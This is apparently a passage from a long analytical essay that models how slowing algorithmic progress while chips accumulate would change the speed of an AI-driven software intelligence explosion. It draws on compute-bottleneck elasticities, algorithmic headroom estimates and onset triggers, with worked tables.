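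The ceiling is proportional to compute, however. Ten times the chips raise it tenfold, from about 6 to about 60 in the more restrictive case. The next table applies the formula to a developer with 1,000 times today's research labour:

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace with today's experiment compute | 32 | 10 | 5 |
| Pace with ten times the experiment compute | 100 | 60 | 39 |
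| Gain from the extra compute | 3.2 times | 5.7 times | 8.1 times |
| Equivalent exponent | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

A tighter bottleneck slows takeoff but makes its pace depend more on the amount of compute. Anyone who argues that scarce compute will keep an intelligence explosion slow should also expect a much faster one where compute is plentiful. A developer with the tightest bottleneck in the table and ten times today's compute progresses faster than one with no hard bottleneck and today's compute.

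Both rows assume the same amount of labour, so the delayed world starts with no more AI researchers than the on-schedule world, but it has ten times the raw compute for their experiments. If raw compute is what limits research, a slowdown that lets chips accumulate removes the main constraint on the takeoff.

### How tight the bottleneck is

Epoch AI's researchers took ρ = −0.4 from Oberfield and Raval's estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Other economic estimates imply maximum speeds from 2 to 100 times today's pace.

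Forethought gives several reasons to expect a looser bottleneck in AI research. The economic studies mostly cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, but automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. Studies over longer periods find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever they have most of. The studies also count workers without accounting for how smart they are. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

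Forethought settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. It gives most weight to the argument that developers have several routes to better AI, some of which don't need compute-heavy experiments, and only one has to work. It also considers a maximum speed below 10 implausible, since researchers with abundant labour could run smaller experiments, stop failures early and optimise every part of the system. But when Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked researchers how fast progress might be with abundant AI labour, they gave a range of 2 to 20 times and stressed how uncertain they were. The bottom of that range is well below the manufacturing ceiling. The table also shows a threefold difference in pace between a ρ of −0.2 and 0 at only 1,000 times the labour, so the remaining range matters more than Forethought suggests when it calls the difference small in the early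 stages.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), further improvements in automated coding matter less and less as experiment compute runs short, and most of the later acceleration comes from research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Lifland, one of the forecasters, expects takeoff to be slightly faster than the model predicts, partly because developers with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. Such a shift would speed up takeoff in the on-schedule world and reduce the advantage of having more chips.

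*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from data on AI companies. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to measure how each company's compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies shift their spending heavily towards the cheaper input, compute and labour are probably substitutes.

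Two versions of the model produced opposite results. In the version that measured compute directly, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) was 2.58, which means that one can easily substitute for the other. In the version that counted near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments comparable in size to a company's largest training runs, σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

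The disagreement arises because computation became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive, as the frontier models kept growing. Companies spent a rising share of their money on compute throughout. If compute is measured in calculations, they seem to have switched to it as its price fell, but if it is measured in frontier experiments, they seem to have kept paying more for something they couldn't do without.

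In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, software progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible because it would mean human researchers alone could set off an explosion. Adding the size of training runs to the direct-compute version greatly changes its estimate, which suggests the simpler version leaves out something important.

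But the data can't support strong conclusions. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption made the number of frontier experiments a company could run constant. They also had to fill in many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

Neither version gives the delayed world a large advantage in experiments. With σ at 2.58 and 1,000 times today's labour, ten times the experiment compute makes research only about 7% faster, because labour can substitute for almost all of that compute. Chips would still matter for running the AI researchers who supply the labour, but both worlds start with the same number of them.

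In the frontier version, the pace depends on research compute divided by training compute. A developer in the delayed world has ten times as much compute for research, but its worse algorithms mean that training an equally capable model also takes ten times as much compute, so it can run no more frontier experiments than it could without the delay. Extra hardware gives the delayed world a large advantage only if compute is hard to replace and useful experiments don't have to grow with frontier training runs.

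Against the frontier view, Forethought argues that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so near-frontier experiments have become rarer over the past ten years, but algorithmic progress hasn't slowed down. It also points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When a developer's software becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments at the same capability level. This helps the case for a software intelligence explosion, but it weakens the case that extra chips would make a delayed one faster. If experiments need AI of a fixed capability, each one takes ten times as much compute in the delayed world because the software there is less efficient, and the two worlds can again run the same number.

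### The slow-corporations thought experiment

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tries to test the bottleneck view by removing labour instead of adding it. It compares three imaginary companies with the same cumulative compute, 10 million years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
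| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Today's median at a frontier company | Like today's frontier companies | Like the world's best 100 |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

SlowCorp has less research labour than NormalCorp, and most readers would expect it to achieve far less. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, which gives them 50 years of working time in one calendar year. If losing labour slows research tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold, and the post's best guess for AutomatedCorp is about 20 times.

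A tenfold speed-up would require ρ above about −0.3, and a 20-fold speed-up would require ρ above −0.23. Either speed-up would rule out the manufacturing figure.

The argument assumes that adding and removing labour have symmetric effects. In the post's counterexample, a farm with a hundredth of its water grows much less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much hardly benefits. According to the post, today's balance of labour and compute is unlikely to be special in this way, because the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012.

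One commenter objected that this growth happened gradually, so researchers had time to adapt. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per employee but working methods designed for a few thousand people with a year to do the work, so it would probably fail because it was unprepared. If AI research had developed under SlowCorp's conditions, training runs would finish in a day and software would choose most of the experiments. SlowCorp might still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody has a reliable intuition about how much slower.

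This objection weakens any intuition about SlowCorp, but it applies less to AutomatedCorp, whose fast-thinking staff could reorganise their own work in weeks.

Another commenter said that the post's author was arguing against the wrong version of the bottleneck view, since total compute grew ten-million-fold but the number of near-frontier experiments did not. The author suggested that AutomatedCorp could run many more relevant experiments by choosing to work on smaller models. This would mean giving up perhaps three orders of magnitude of training compute, or a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter doubted that small models are informative enough. Models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, are too weak to learn to reason or use tools, so developers experimenting on them might never have discovered how to train those skills.

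Both positions have some support. Many techniques that looked promising in small models have failed in large ones, but developers also use several methods first found at much smaller scales. The thought experiment makes a very low ceiling harder to believe, especially if the researchers are faster and better as well as more numerous. But it doesn't show whether research needs large experiments, which is the part of the dispute that matters most for a world with extra chips.

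### Waiting for results

AutomatedCorp gets much of its advantage from thinking speed, which doesn't incur the penalty for parallel work. More chips mainly provide more copies, and more copies can't shorten a sequence in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. A developer that runs a thousand week-long tests at once still waits a week for the results.

Training runs have the same problem. The slow-corporations post sets aside the fact that AutomatedCorp, taken literally, could spend five years on a single training run using 50,000 chips. A real company would have to do the same work in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, and not every run can be split across that many. Some critics of fast takeoff add that today's models acquire deep new skills only through retraining, which is far slower than their thinking. If research requires such skills, retraining would limit its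 pace no matter how quickly the models produced ideas.

Suppose takeoff would last 365 days in the on-schedule world, and 30 of those days consist of waiting that extra compute can't shorten. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute makes everything else five times faster:

| Compute | Length of takeoff | Speed-up | Speed-up without the waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 days | 1 | 1 |
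| 10 times | 97 days | 3.8 times | 5 times |
| 100 times | 43 days | 8.4 times | 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 33 days | 11 times | 125 times |

The 30-day wait is an invented figure, but any fixed wait has a similar effect, which matters little for the first tenfold increase in compute but dominates by the third. The fivefold rule is therefore more reliable for a short slowdown than for a long one. The 25-fold and 600-fold speed-ups in Forethought's critique of Plan A depend on the rule holding over two and four orders of magnitude, respectively.

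AI researchers could reduce some of the waiting by using smaller models, stopping failed runs early or preparing several follow-up experiments before the first result arrives. Preparing for several outcomes uses extra compute to save time, so a developer with more chips could do more of it. But to compress a year of progress into a day, developers would have to avoid almost every wait at once, with hardly any time to check that their shortcuts worked.

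## How the remaining room for better algorithms sets the pace

More chips let a developer search faster for better algorithms, but the pace of progress also depends on what remains to be found. Here "headroom" refers to both the slope, which is how much harder each improvement is than the last, and the ceiling, which is the level of efficiency that software cannot pass.

### Slope and ceiling

In the growth equation, β is the slope. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it slows progress but never stops it. With β at 0.25, a developer whose software became a billion times as efficient would still be improving it, but about 180 times more slowly for the same effort. A ceiling, by contrast, stops progress regardless of effort.

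The slope affects speed from the first day. Suppose two developers put the same effort into research, but one has software a tenth as efficient as the other's. The developer with the less efficient software still has the easier improvements to make, so it progresses 1.8 times as fast as the other if β is 0.25 and 2.7 times as fast if β is 0.43. These ratios are the same whether the limit is three orders of magnitude away or thirty. Equal effort is hard to achieve, though, because worse software usually also means fewer or weaker AI researchers.

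A limit on how good algorithms can get may go unnoticed until they are close to it. Ord's simplest example is logistic growth, the S-shaped curve of a population filling its habitat. Growth has slowed by only 1% when the population is two orders of magnitude below its limit, and by 10% at one order of magnitude below. If software behaved like this, a developer with ten orders of magnitude of improvement left and one with twelve would progress at the same rate through years' worth of gains.

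### How far away the limit might be

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives the most detailed estimate of how much algorithms can still improve. It estimates how far the first AI that can fully automate AI research would fall short of human learning, and then how far human learning falls short of the best possible.

They estimate the shortfall by counting arithmetic operations. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, then 30 years of learning takes about 10^24. They suppose that a developer trains the first fully automated AI researcher with 10^28 operations, and that this AI then needs about as much computation as a brain to do the same work. The AI would have used 10,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the job, or 4 orders of magnitude more. They use a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude because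 they are unsure how much computation both the brain and the training run would use.

For the distance beyond human learning, they list seven ways to improve on the brain and guess how much each could add:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Learning only what the job requires | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
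| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the strengths of different people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication within large teams | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high figures to 14. Davidson and Houlden lowered the high estimate to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first step gives a total of 6 to 16. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that total equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

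The largest item in the table comes from applying a 2022 DeepMind finding to the human brain. Researchers there found that a language model learns most efficiently from about 20 pieces of text for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but, at one data point a second, takes in 10^9 data points in 30 years. DeepMind's rule implies that the brain is far too large for the amount it learns from, and that a better-balanced system could match it with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less training. But nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, and one data point a second is a crude summary of what a person sees and hears.

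Other items are supported by arguments but not by any real measurement. Signals cross the brain slowly, and each synapse can adjust only to what happens near it, whereas a training program can update a whole network at once. The brain's learning algorithm also had to fit into a genome of about a billion bits. These are good reasons to expect room for improvement, but we can't tell from them whether a better algorithm would be 30 times as efficient or 3,000 times. Davidson has said that several of the figures are guesses from people with relevant expertise, and the paper calls the distance to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty".

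History gives some reason to doubt the higher figures. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it did not find a much larger gain at any fixed level of performance. However, that research measured how little compute a developer needs to reproduce an old capability, which has a hard limit because any capability requires some minimum amount of compute. Davidson and Houlden are estimating how much more capability a developer could get from the same compute, where there may be more room for improvement.

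Two other publications give similar figures but add little independent support. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software has about 12 orders of magnitude of room to improve. It assumes a larger training run, of 10^29 operations, which puts the gap to human learning at 5 orders of magnitude, and it takes the further 4 to 10 from Davidson and Houlden. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, a figure that comes from the same comparison. It also says that progress may level off well before the ceiling. If progress is equally likely to stop anywhere along the way, a ceiling 12 orders of magnitude away implies an expected gain of 6.

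The comparison with human learning also shows how a slowdown would leave more room for algorithms to improve. If worse algorithms meant that the first automated researcher took 10^29 operations to train instead of 10^28, it would start out 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning instead of 4.

Some parts of software may have much less room for improvement than others, which a single figure for all software can hide. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already use 50% of what the chip can do, their efficiency can at most double, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. AI will probably be better at improving some parts than others, which would produce bursts of progress. Each burst would end when the part being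 improved neared its limit, or when a part that AI couldn't improve began to hold back the rest.

### A limit that slows research in advance

In Davidson and Houlden's model, the returns to research, r, fall by the same amount each time software doubles in efficiency and reach zero at the limit, so progress becomes increasingly hard well before software reaches that limit. With αλ fixed at their central value of 0.3, β rises as r falls, from about 0.18 when r is 1.7 to 0.6 when r is 0.5.

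Suppose r is 1.7 and 10 orders of magnitude remain. Then r loses 0.17 with each order of magnitude and falls below 1 after about 4 of them:

r = 1.7 − 0.17 × (orders of magnitude gained)

Progress accelerates until that point, but only to twice its starting pace, and then slows. It returns to the starting pace after efficiency has improved by almost 7 orders of magnitude. After 8, it has slowed to little more than a third of the starting pace, with a hundredfold improvement in efficiency still theoretically possible.

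Davidson and Houlden estimate 1.7 for the mid-2020s, then subtract about 0.5 for three orders of magnitude of progress before 2030, which gives their central estimate of 1.2 at onset. If the decline continued at the same rate, only 7 orders of magnitude would remain at that point, but their simulation uses a central figure of 11. Even with 11, progress accelerates for less than 2 orders of magnitude and peaks only about 12% above its starting pace. Nearly all the speed in their central case therefore comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research.

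### Two more orders of magnitude at onset

If a slowdown means that 12 orders of magnitude of algorithmic improvement remain when AI takes over research, instead of 10, then r is 2.04 instead of 1.70. Progress then accelerates for about 6 orders of magnitude instead of 4.

The next table shows both cases with r falling smoothly. In both, compute is fixed and software initially doubles every 11 days, eight times as fast as the recent rate of once every three months. Any difference between the cases therefore comes from r alone.

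| | 10 orders of magnitude left | 12 orders of magnitude left |
|---|---|---|
| r at onset | 1.70 | 2.04 |
| Progress accelerates for | 4.1 orders of magnitude | 6.1 orders of magnitude |
| Peak pace compared with the start | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |
| Time to gain 1 order of magnitude | 33 days | 32 days |
| Time to gain 3 | 81 days | 73 days |
| Time to gain 6 | 142 days | 108 days |
| Time to gain 8 | 237 days | 130 days |

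The extra headroom hardly matters at first, saving one day on the first order of magnitude and about a week on the first three. It matters much more later, when the developer with less headroom is already slowing down and the other is still near its peak speed.

Whether this counts as a faster takeoff therefore depends on how far apart the two capability levels are. Davidson and Houlden estimate, very roughly, that going from the AI that first automates research to a superintelligent AI researcher takes six years of progress at the recent pace, or about 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Across that gap, two extra orders of magnitude of room for better algorithms shorten the takeoff by about a quarter. This leaves meaningfully less time for anyone trying to keep up, but the effect is much smaller than the initial eightfold speed-up.

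The answer also depends on how far software is from its ceiling, which is uncertain. If r is 1.7 and only 6 orders of magnitude of improvement remain, progress accelerates for the first 2.5, and having two more left to gain would raise r by 0.57. If 16 remain, progress accelerates for the first 6.6, and having two more would raise r by only 0.21. A slowdown therefore speeds up takeoff most when software is already close to its limits, which is also when takeoff would otherwise end soonest.

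A higher limit on algorithmic progress mostly makes long explosions longer. Davidson later reran the full simulation with room for up to 16 orders of magnitude beyond human learning, instead of 10. The chance of compressing three years of progress into one hardly changed, but the chance of compressing ten years into one rose by about ten percentage points.

All of this assumes that r falls in a straight line, and Davidson and Houlden warn that the assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might stay near their present level until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit. In that case, a developer with 12 orders of magnitude left at onset would have the same r as one with 10, and the two would improve at the same pace for the first nine orders of magnitude. Or returns might worsen early, perhaps because most of the remaining improvements need experiments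 too large for anyone to run. The two orders of magnitude that a slowdown left unused might then be among the last easy ones, and could make up most of the accelerating phase.

Ord describes a different limit, on the pace of progress itself. Every improvement requires a feedback loop in which an AI develops a better system, which then takes over the work. Ord calls the length of one loop the generation time. It may be seconds for a change to the program that lets a model use tools, months for a better training method, and decades for a new way of making chips. AI can shorten many of these loops, but probably not to zero.

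On this view, progress accelerates while the loops are getting shorter, continues at a fast but steady rate, and then levels off near the ceiling. Once the loops are as short as they can be, more headroom makes the fast phase longer but not faster, so the extra two orders of magnitude would hardly change the time between two nearby capability levels.

### Could the ceiling move?

This section has so far assumed that the ceiling is the same for everyone, but some algorithms work only with a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. Similarly, Davidson and Houlden argue that each new scale of hardware may have brought its own easy discoveries. They cut their estimate of r from 3 to 1.7 because those discoveries would run out if the hardware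 stopped growing.

This matters if chips accumulate during the slowdown. A developer with ten times the compute might have a higher ceiling, as well as being further below it. It would also be working at a hardware scale that few people had been allowed to explore, so r might be higher than the straight-line rule implies. Nobody has estimated the size of this effect, and the table above leaves it out.

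A new paradigm could raise the limit much further. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence from the limits of neural networks, and notes that the best possible neural network may be far less capable than the best system of some other kind using the same compute. Discovering such a system during takeoff would reset the room for improvement to a new, unknown amount. Davidson and Houlden's model leaves out both this possibility and the opposite one, that the current approach stops yielding progress soon after AI takes over research. They say the model therefore understates the chance of both very large and very small explosions.

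A new paradigm would weaken the link between a slowdown and a steeper takeoff. If AI researchers in both worlds soon switched to a kind of system that allowed another 15 orders of magnitude of improvement, it would matter little that one world had begun with two extra orders of magnitude of improvements to neural networks. The link stays strong only if both worlds keep using roughly today's methods until they near the limit. That seems plausible for the first few orders of magnitude but much less so for the last few, because by then AI systems far more capable than people would have been looking for alternatives.

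Past gains may also be a poor guide to those that remain. Tadepalli assumes that returns to research stay constant however far software advances, with no ceiling, though the historical record includes one-time gains. If Epoch AI is right that most software progress may have come from better data, much of that record reflects developers learning to use existing text. AI researchers would need to create new data, perhaps by building practice problems or recording their own work. This could be slower than collecting text from the internet, or faster because most of that text wasn't written to teach anyone how to do a job.

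Limits on data could also make effective compute a misleading measure of capability. Ord notes that more compute may not help much with tasks whose answers a computer can't check. A developer could therefore increase its effective compute by many orders of magnitude while its systems stayed weak at those tasks.

Ord shows mathematically that we cannot determine from returns over any finite period whether growth will eventually explode. The practical questions about a slowdown concern the first few orders of magnitude after recursive self-improvement begins. Today's trends are a better guide to that stage than to the long-run limit, but forecasts of it are still extrapolations.

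### Would an explosion last that long?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that the experiment bottleneck would stall software progress long before it came near any ceiling. If the elasticity from US manufacturing applied to AI research, a software explosion would "fizzle out" after less than a tenfold improvement.

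They also note that, of the fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter. They add that programming tools had already automated much of the work of research without causing a dramatic acceleration. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled weakens this second argument, though a doubling is far from an explosion.

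Forethought replies that the source of "less than an order of magnitude" is unclear, and interprets the claim as the sixfold speed limit implied by the manufacturing figure. A speed limit doesn't determine how long progress would accelerate, but the production formula with a hard bottleneck does, because labour counts for less and less as it outgrows the compute for experiments.

Suppose labour and experiments have equal weight at first, and r starts at 1.7. If ρ is −0.4, the manufacturing figure, labour's weight falls from 50% to 29% by the time the AI workforce has grown ninefold. By then r has fallen to 1 and the acceleration is over. Because the workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, efficiency has also grown ninefold, just under one order of magnitude, as Erdil and Barnett say. If r starts at 1.2, the acceleration ends when efficiency has grown only 2.3-fold.

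Their conclusion therefore follows from their assumption, and the dispute is about whether that assumption fits AI research. If ρ is −0.2, the bottom of the range Forethought considers likely, and r is 1.7, acceleration lasts until the total gain is about 80-fold, or nearly two orders of magnitude. That is longer than Erdil and Barnett expect, but less than half as long as in the straight-line model, which has no hard bottleneck.

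The best reply is Forethought's point that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Labour would then never outgrow the supply of experiments, so a shortage of experiments wouldn't end the acceleration. The reply fails if research needs near-frontier experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's data don't settle whether it does.

Neither side is very confident. Erdil and Barnett say there is no good estimate of how well labour can replace compute in AI research, and that they can't rule out an explosion. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, by contrast, calls very rapid improvement after automation "quite plausible" and says the bottlenecks are not clearly strong enough to prevent it. Forethought's reply gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software gains at least 5 orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

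If Erdil and Barnett are right, a developer with 12 orders of magnitude of algorithmic improvement left and one with 10 would both stop accelerating within the first order of magnitude, so the extra room would make no difference. How hard improvements are to find would still matter, because the developer with less advanced software would have easier ones available from the start.

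## What a slowdown changes at the starting point

If governments slow algorithmic progress but not chip production, developers will have more compute when recursive self-improvement begins. Their software may also be less advanced, depending on what triggers the self-improvement.

Recursive self-improvement might have a software trigger, meaning that AI can take over research only after someone finds particular methods, such as a way for models to keep learning on the job, that no number of chips could replace. Muehlhauser and Bostrom described a similar case, in which hardware is plentiful before the right algorithms are found. Alternatively, self-improvement might have an effective-compute trigger, meaning that it starts when physical compute multiplied by software efficiency reaches a certain level. Developers could then make up for worse algorithms by training on more chips.

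Takeoff forecasters usually assume that takeoff starts when effective compute reaches a threshold. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe how the AI Futures Project's model sets the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They used to derive this threshold from METR's time horizons, but they couldn't tell which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers. Both methods leave the threshold uncertain, but both let a developer get closer to it through either chips or algorithms.

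### Onset at a fixed level of software

The delay multiplies the compute available at onset by a factor m. Combining each trigger with the growth equation gives the change in takeoff speed. This is a derivation, not a published forecast, and it uses the illustrative values α = 0.5, λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 (so r = 1.2) and m = 10. It assumes that compute stays fixed after onset, that the restrictions end at onset, and that developers in both worlds divide their compute among uses in the same way.

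With research automated, the growth equation is:

g = k · C^λ · A^(αλ − β)

Under a software trigger, A is the same in both worlds, and so is the headroom. Only C differs, so the delayed world progresses m^λ times as fast. With ten times the compute, the ratio is 10^0.6, or about 4.0. The developer has ten times as many AI researchers and ten times the compute for their experiments, but crowding limits the increase in pace to about fourfold.

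This compares the time between two levels of software. If the later milestone is instead an amount of effective compute, the delayed world also starts closer to it, because it runs equally good software on ten times the hardware. If the milestone is a thousand times the on-schedule world's effective compute at onset, the delayed world needs only a hundredfold gain and gets there nearly six times as fast.

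### Onset at a fixed amount of effective compute

Under an effective-compute trigger, both worlds start at the same E = A · C. The delayed world has m times the compute, so its software is m times less efficient. Replacing A with E/C gives:

g = k · C^λ · (E/C)^(αλ − β)

g = k · E^(αλ − β) · C^(λ(1−α) + β)

Since E is the same in both worlds, only the last term differs. Its exponent is 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so ten times the compute makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. This exponent is near the bottom of the 0.5 to 0.9 range that forecasters' estimates suggest for total compute.

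The 0.3 comes from experiments, since ten times the experiment compute makes research 2.0 times as fast. The 0.25 comes from the easier ideas not yet found because of the slowdown, which make research another 1.8 times as fast. There is no term for labour because the poorer software makes each AI researcher need ten times as much compute, which uses up the extra chips.

The ratio is the same at every level of E, so it applies throughout the takeoff. With an eightfold initial speed-up and an r of 1.2, a thousandfold gain takes about 98 days in the on-schedule world and 28 in the delayed world.

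The slowdown matters less when takeoff would be more explosive. If αλ stays at 0.3 and only β changes, the delayed world is 5.4 times as fast at r = 0.7 and 2.8 times as fast at r = 2. At r = 1, it is 4.0 times as fast under both triggers. When ideas quickly get harder to find, takeoff is slow, but a developer who still has easy ideas left to find gains more from them.

Over Davidson and Houlden's range for r, the multiplier falls from 11 at r = 0.4 to 2.4 at r = 3.6. If the first doubling takes 30 days in the on-schedule world, the delay cuts the time needed for a thousandfold gain from almost five years to about five months at r = 0.4, and from five and a half months to ten weeks at r = 3.6.

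The choice of trigger has much less effect. Compute might partly make up for missing algorithms, with ten times the chips offsetting software that is only three times worse. For any such trade-off between compute and algorithms, the multiplier is between 3.5 and 4.0.

### What limits the research

A change in what limits research has a larger effect on the multiplier. The next table breaks each result into three factors, which multiply to give the last column:

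| Assumption, with ten times the compute | AI researchers | Experiments | Easier ideas | Takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software trigger | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Effective-compute trigger | 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Same trigger, experiments grow with frontier runs | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Same trigger, running costs rise with the square root of training compute | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Same trigger, compute alone limits research | 1 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 7.1 |

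If experiments have to grow with frontier training runs to be useful, the delayed world can't run more of them than the on-schedule world. Its takeoff is still 1.8 times as fast, but only because it has easier ideas left to find.

Experiments might have to grow like this because many algorithms help more at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example involving mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model. In the example, the design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in one of 10^25. A developer who tested only small models would have little reason to adopt it.

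The same example shows that C and A aren't fully separate. Ten times the hardware would by itself make some known algorithms more efficient, so the delayed world might reach onset with even fewer discoveries than the formula implies. But Davidson thinks scale-dependent algorithms only slightly weaken the case for a software intelligence explosion, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

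The main formula assumes that if worse algorithms make a model ten times as expensive to train, they also make it ten times as expensive to run. The square-root case assumes that running costs rise only with the square root of training costs. Developers usually spend a larger training budget partly on a bigger model and partly on more data, and only the bigger model costs more to run. If a tenfold rise in training costs raises running costs only 3.2-fold, ten times the chips can run 3.2 times as many AI researchers, and takeoff is 5.0 times as fast.

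The last row sets α to zero, so extra researchers add nothing and only experiments contribute. The exponent is then λ + β, or 0.85, and takeoff is about seven times as fast, the largest multiplier in the table. But this is also the least explosive takeoff in the table, because better software no longer supplies useful labour, so r is zero and progress slows from the first day in both worlds.

### Less advanced software on the same chips

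In the formula, poor software does not speed up takeoff on its own. Suppose two developers have the same chips, but one has software a tenth as efficient as the other's. The exponent of A is αλ − β, or 0.05, so the developer with the less efficient software progresses 0.89 times as fast.

The developer with poorer software has easier ideas left to find, which makes its research 1.8 times as fast, but it can run only a tenth as many AI researchers, which halves the pace. Whenever r is above 1, having fewer researchers slows research more than the easier ideas speed it up. At an r of 0.7, the developer with poorer software starts about 35% faster.

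This developer also has one more order of magnitude of software progress left than the other developer before it reaches the limits. But it has to make that progress just to reach the other developer's starting point, and from there its takeoff is identical. So with compute fixed, a software delay only puts a developer at an earlier point on the same path.

If algorithmic progress slows, recursive self-improvement starts later but then goes faster, because developers have more hardware by that point. The extra hardware lets them run more experiments. It also lets AI take over research with weaker algorithms than it would otherwise need, while easy improvements are still left to find.

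### How much extra compute a slowdown leaves

Only a long delay would give compute time to grow tenfold. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) projects that compute will grow 180% a year, and at that rate tenfold growth takes 2.2 years. How long a slowdown delays the onset of recursive self-improvement depends on the trigger.

Suppose a developer is two orders of magnitude of effective compute short of onset. Its compute grows at that rate and its software improves tenfold a year, so it would reach onset in about 17 months. A government then either halves the pace of software progress or stops it completely, and lifts the restriction at onset:

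| | Software trigger | Effective-compute trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Software at half pace: delay to onset | 17 months | 9 months |
| Extra compute at onset | 4.1 times | 2.1 times |
| Takeoff speed | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Software stopped: delay to onset | As long as the rule lasts | 3.1 years |
| Extra compute at onset | 2.8 times for each year | 24 times |
| Takeoff speed | 1.9 times for each year | 5.8 times |

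If recursive self-improvement begins at a threshold of effective compute, the growing supply of chips makes up for part of a software slowdown. Halving the rate of software progress delays onset by only nine months, so relatively little extra compute builds up. Even if software progress stopped, chips alone would reach the threshold in four and a half years.

Under a software trigger, the chips don't bring onset closer, so the same rule delays it longer. If the rule stops software progress completely, onset can't happen while it is in force, but each additional year of the rule makes the eventual takeoff almost twice as fast. These figures depend on the assumption that compute keeps growing at the same rate even though the AI it runs improves more slowly.

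### Riché's model of a pause

Maxime Riché studied a similar problem in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023). The model treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as three pools of possible improvement, which developers use up on the way to a fixed takeoff threshold.

Before takeoff, developers use about 4% of what remains in each pool every year. After takeoff, the rate is a hundred times higher, adjusted for how long each kind of improvement takes. Building a supercomputer, for example, takes longer than changing software.

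For software, Riché also multiplies the rate by the fourth root of investment. A training budget a hundred times as large produces a model ten times as big, trained on ten times as much data. The supercomputer that trained it can then run ten times as many copies of the finished model as the smaller budget would allow. Riché takes a second square root because the copies think alike, so a hundred times as many produce only ten times as much. A hundredfold increase in investment therefore makes software research about 3.2 times as fast.

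In the main simulation, developers use the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff. The peak pace of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the fourth-root effect, it rises only from 25.5 to 28, so nearly all the acceleration comes from running more AI researchers.

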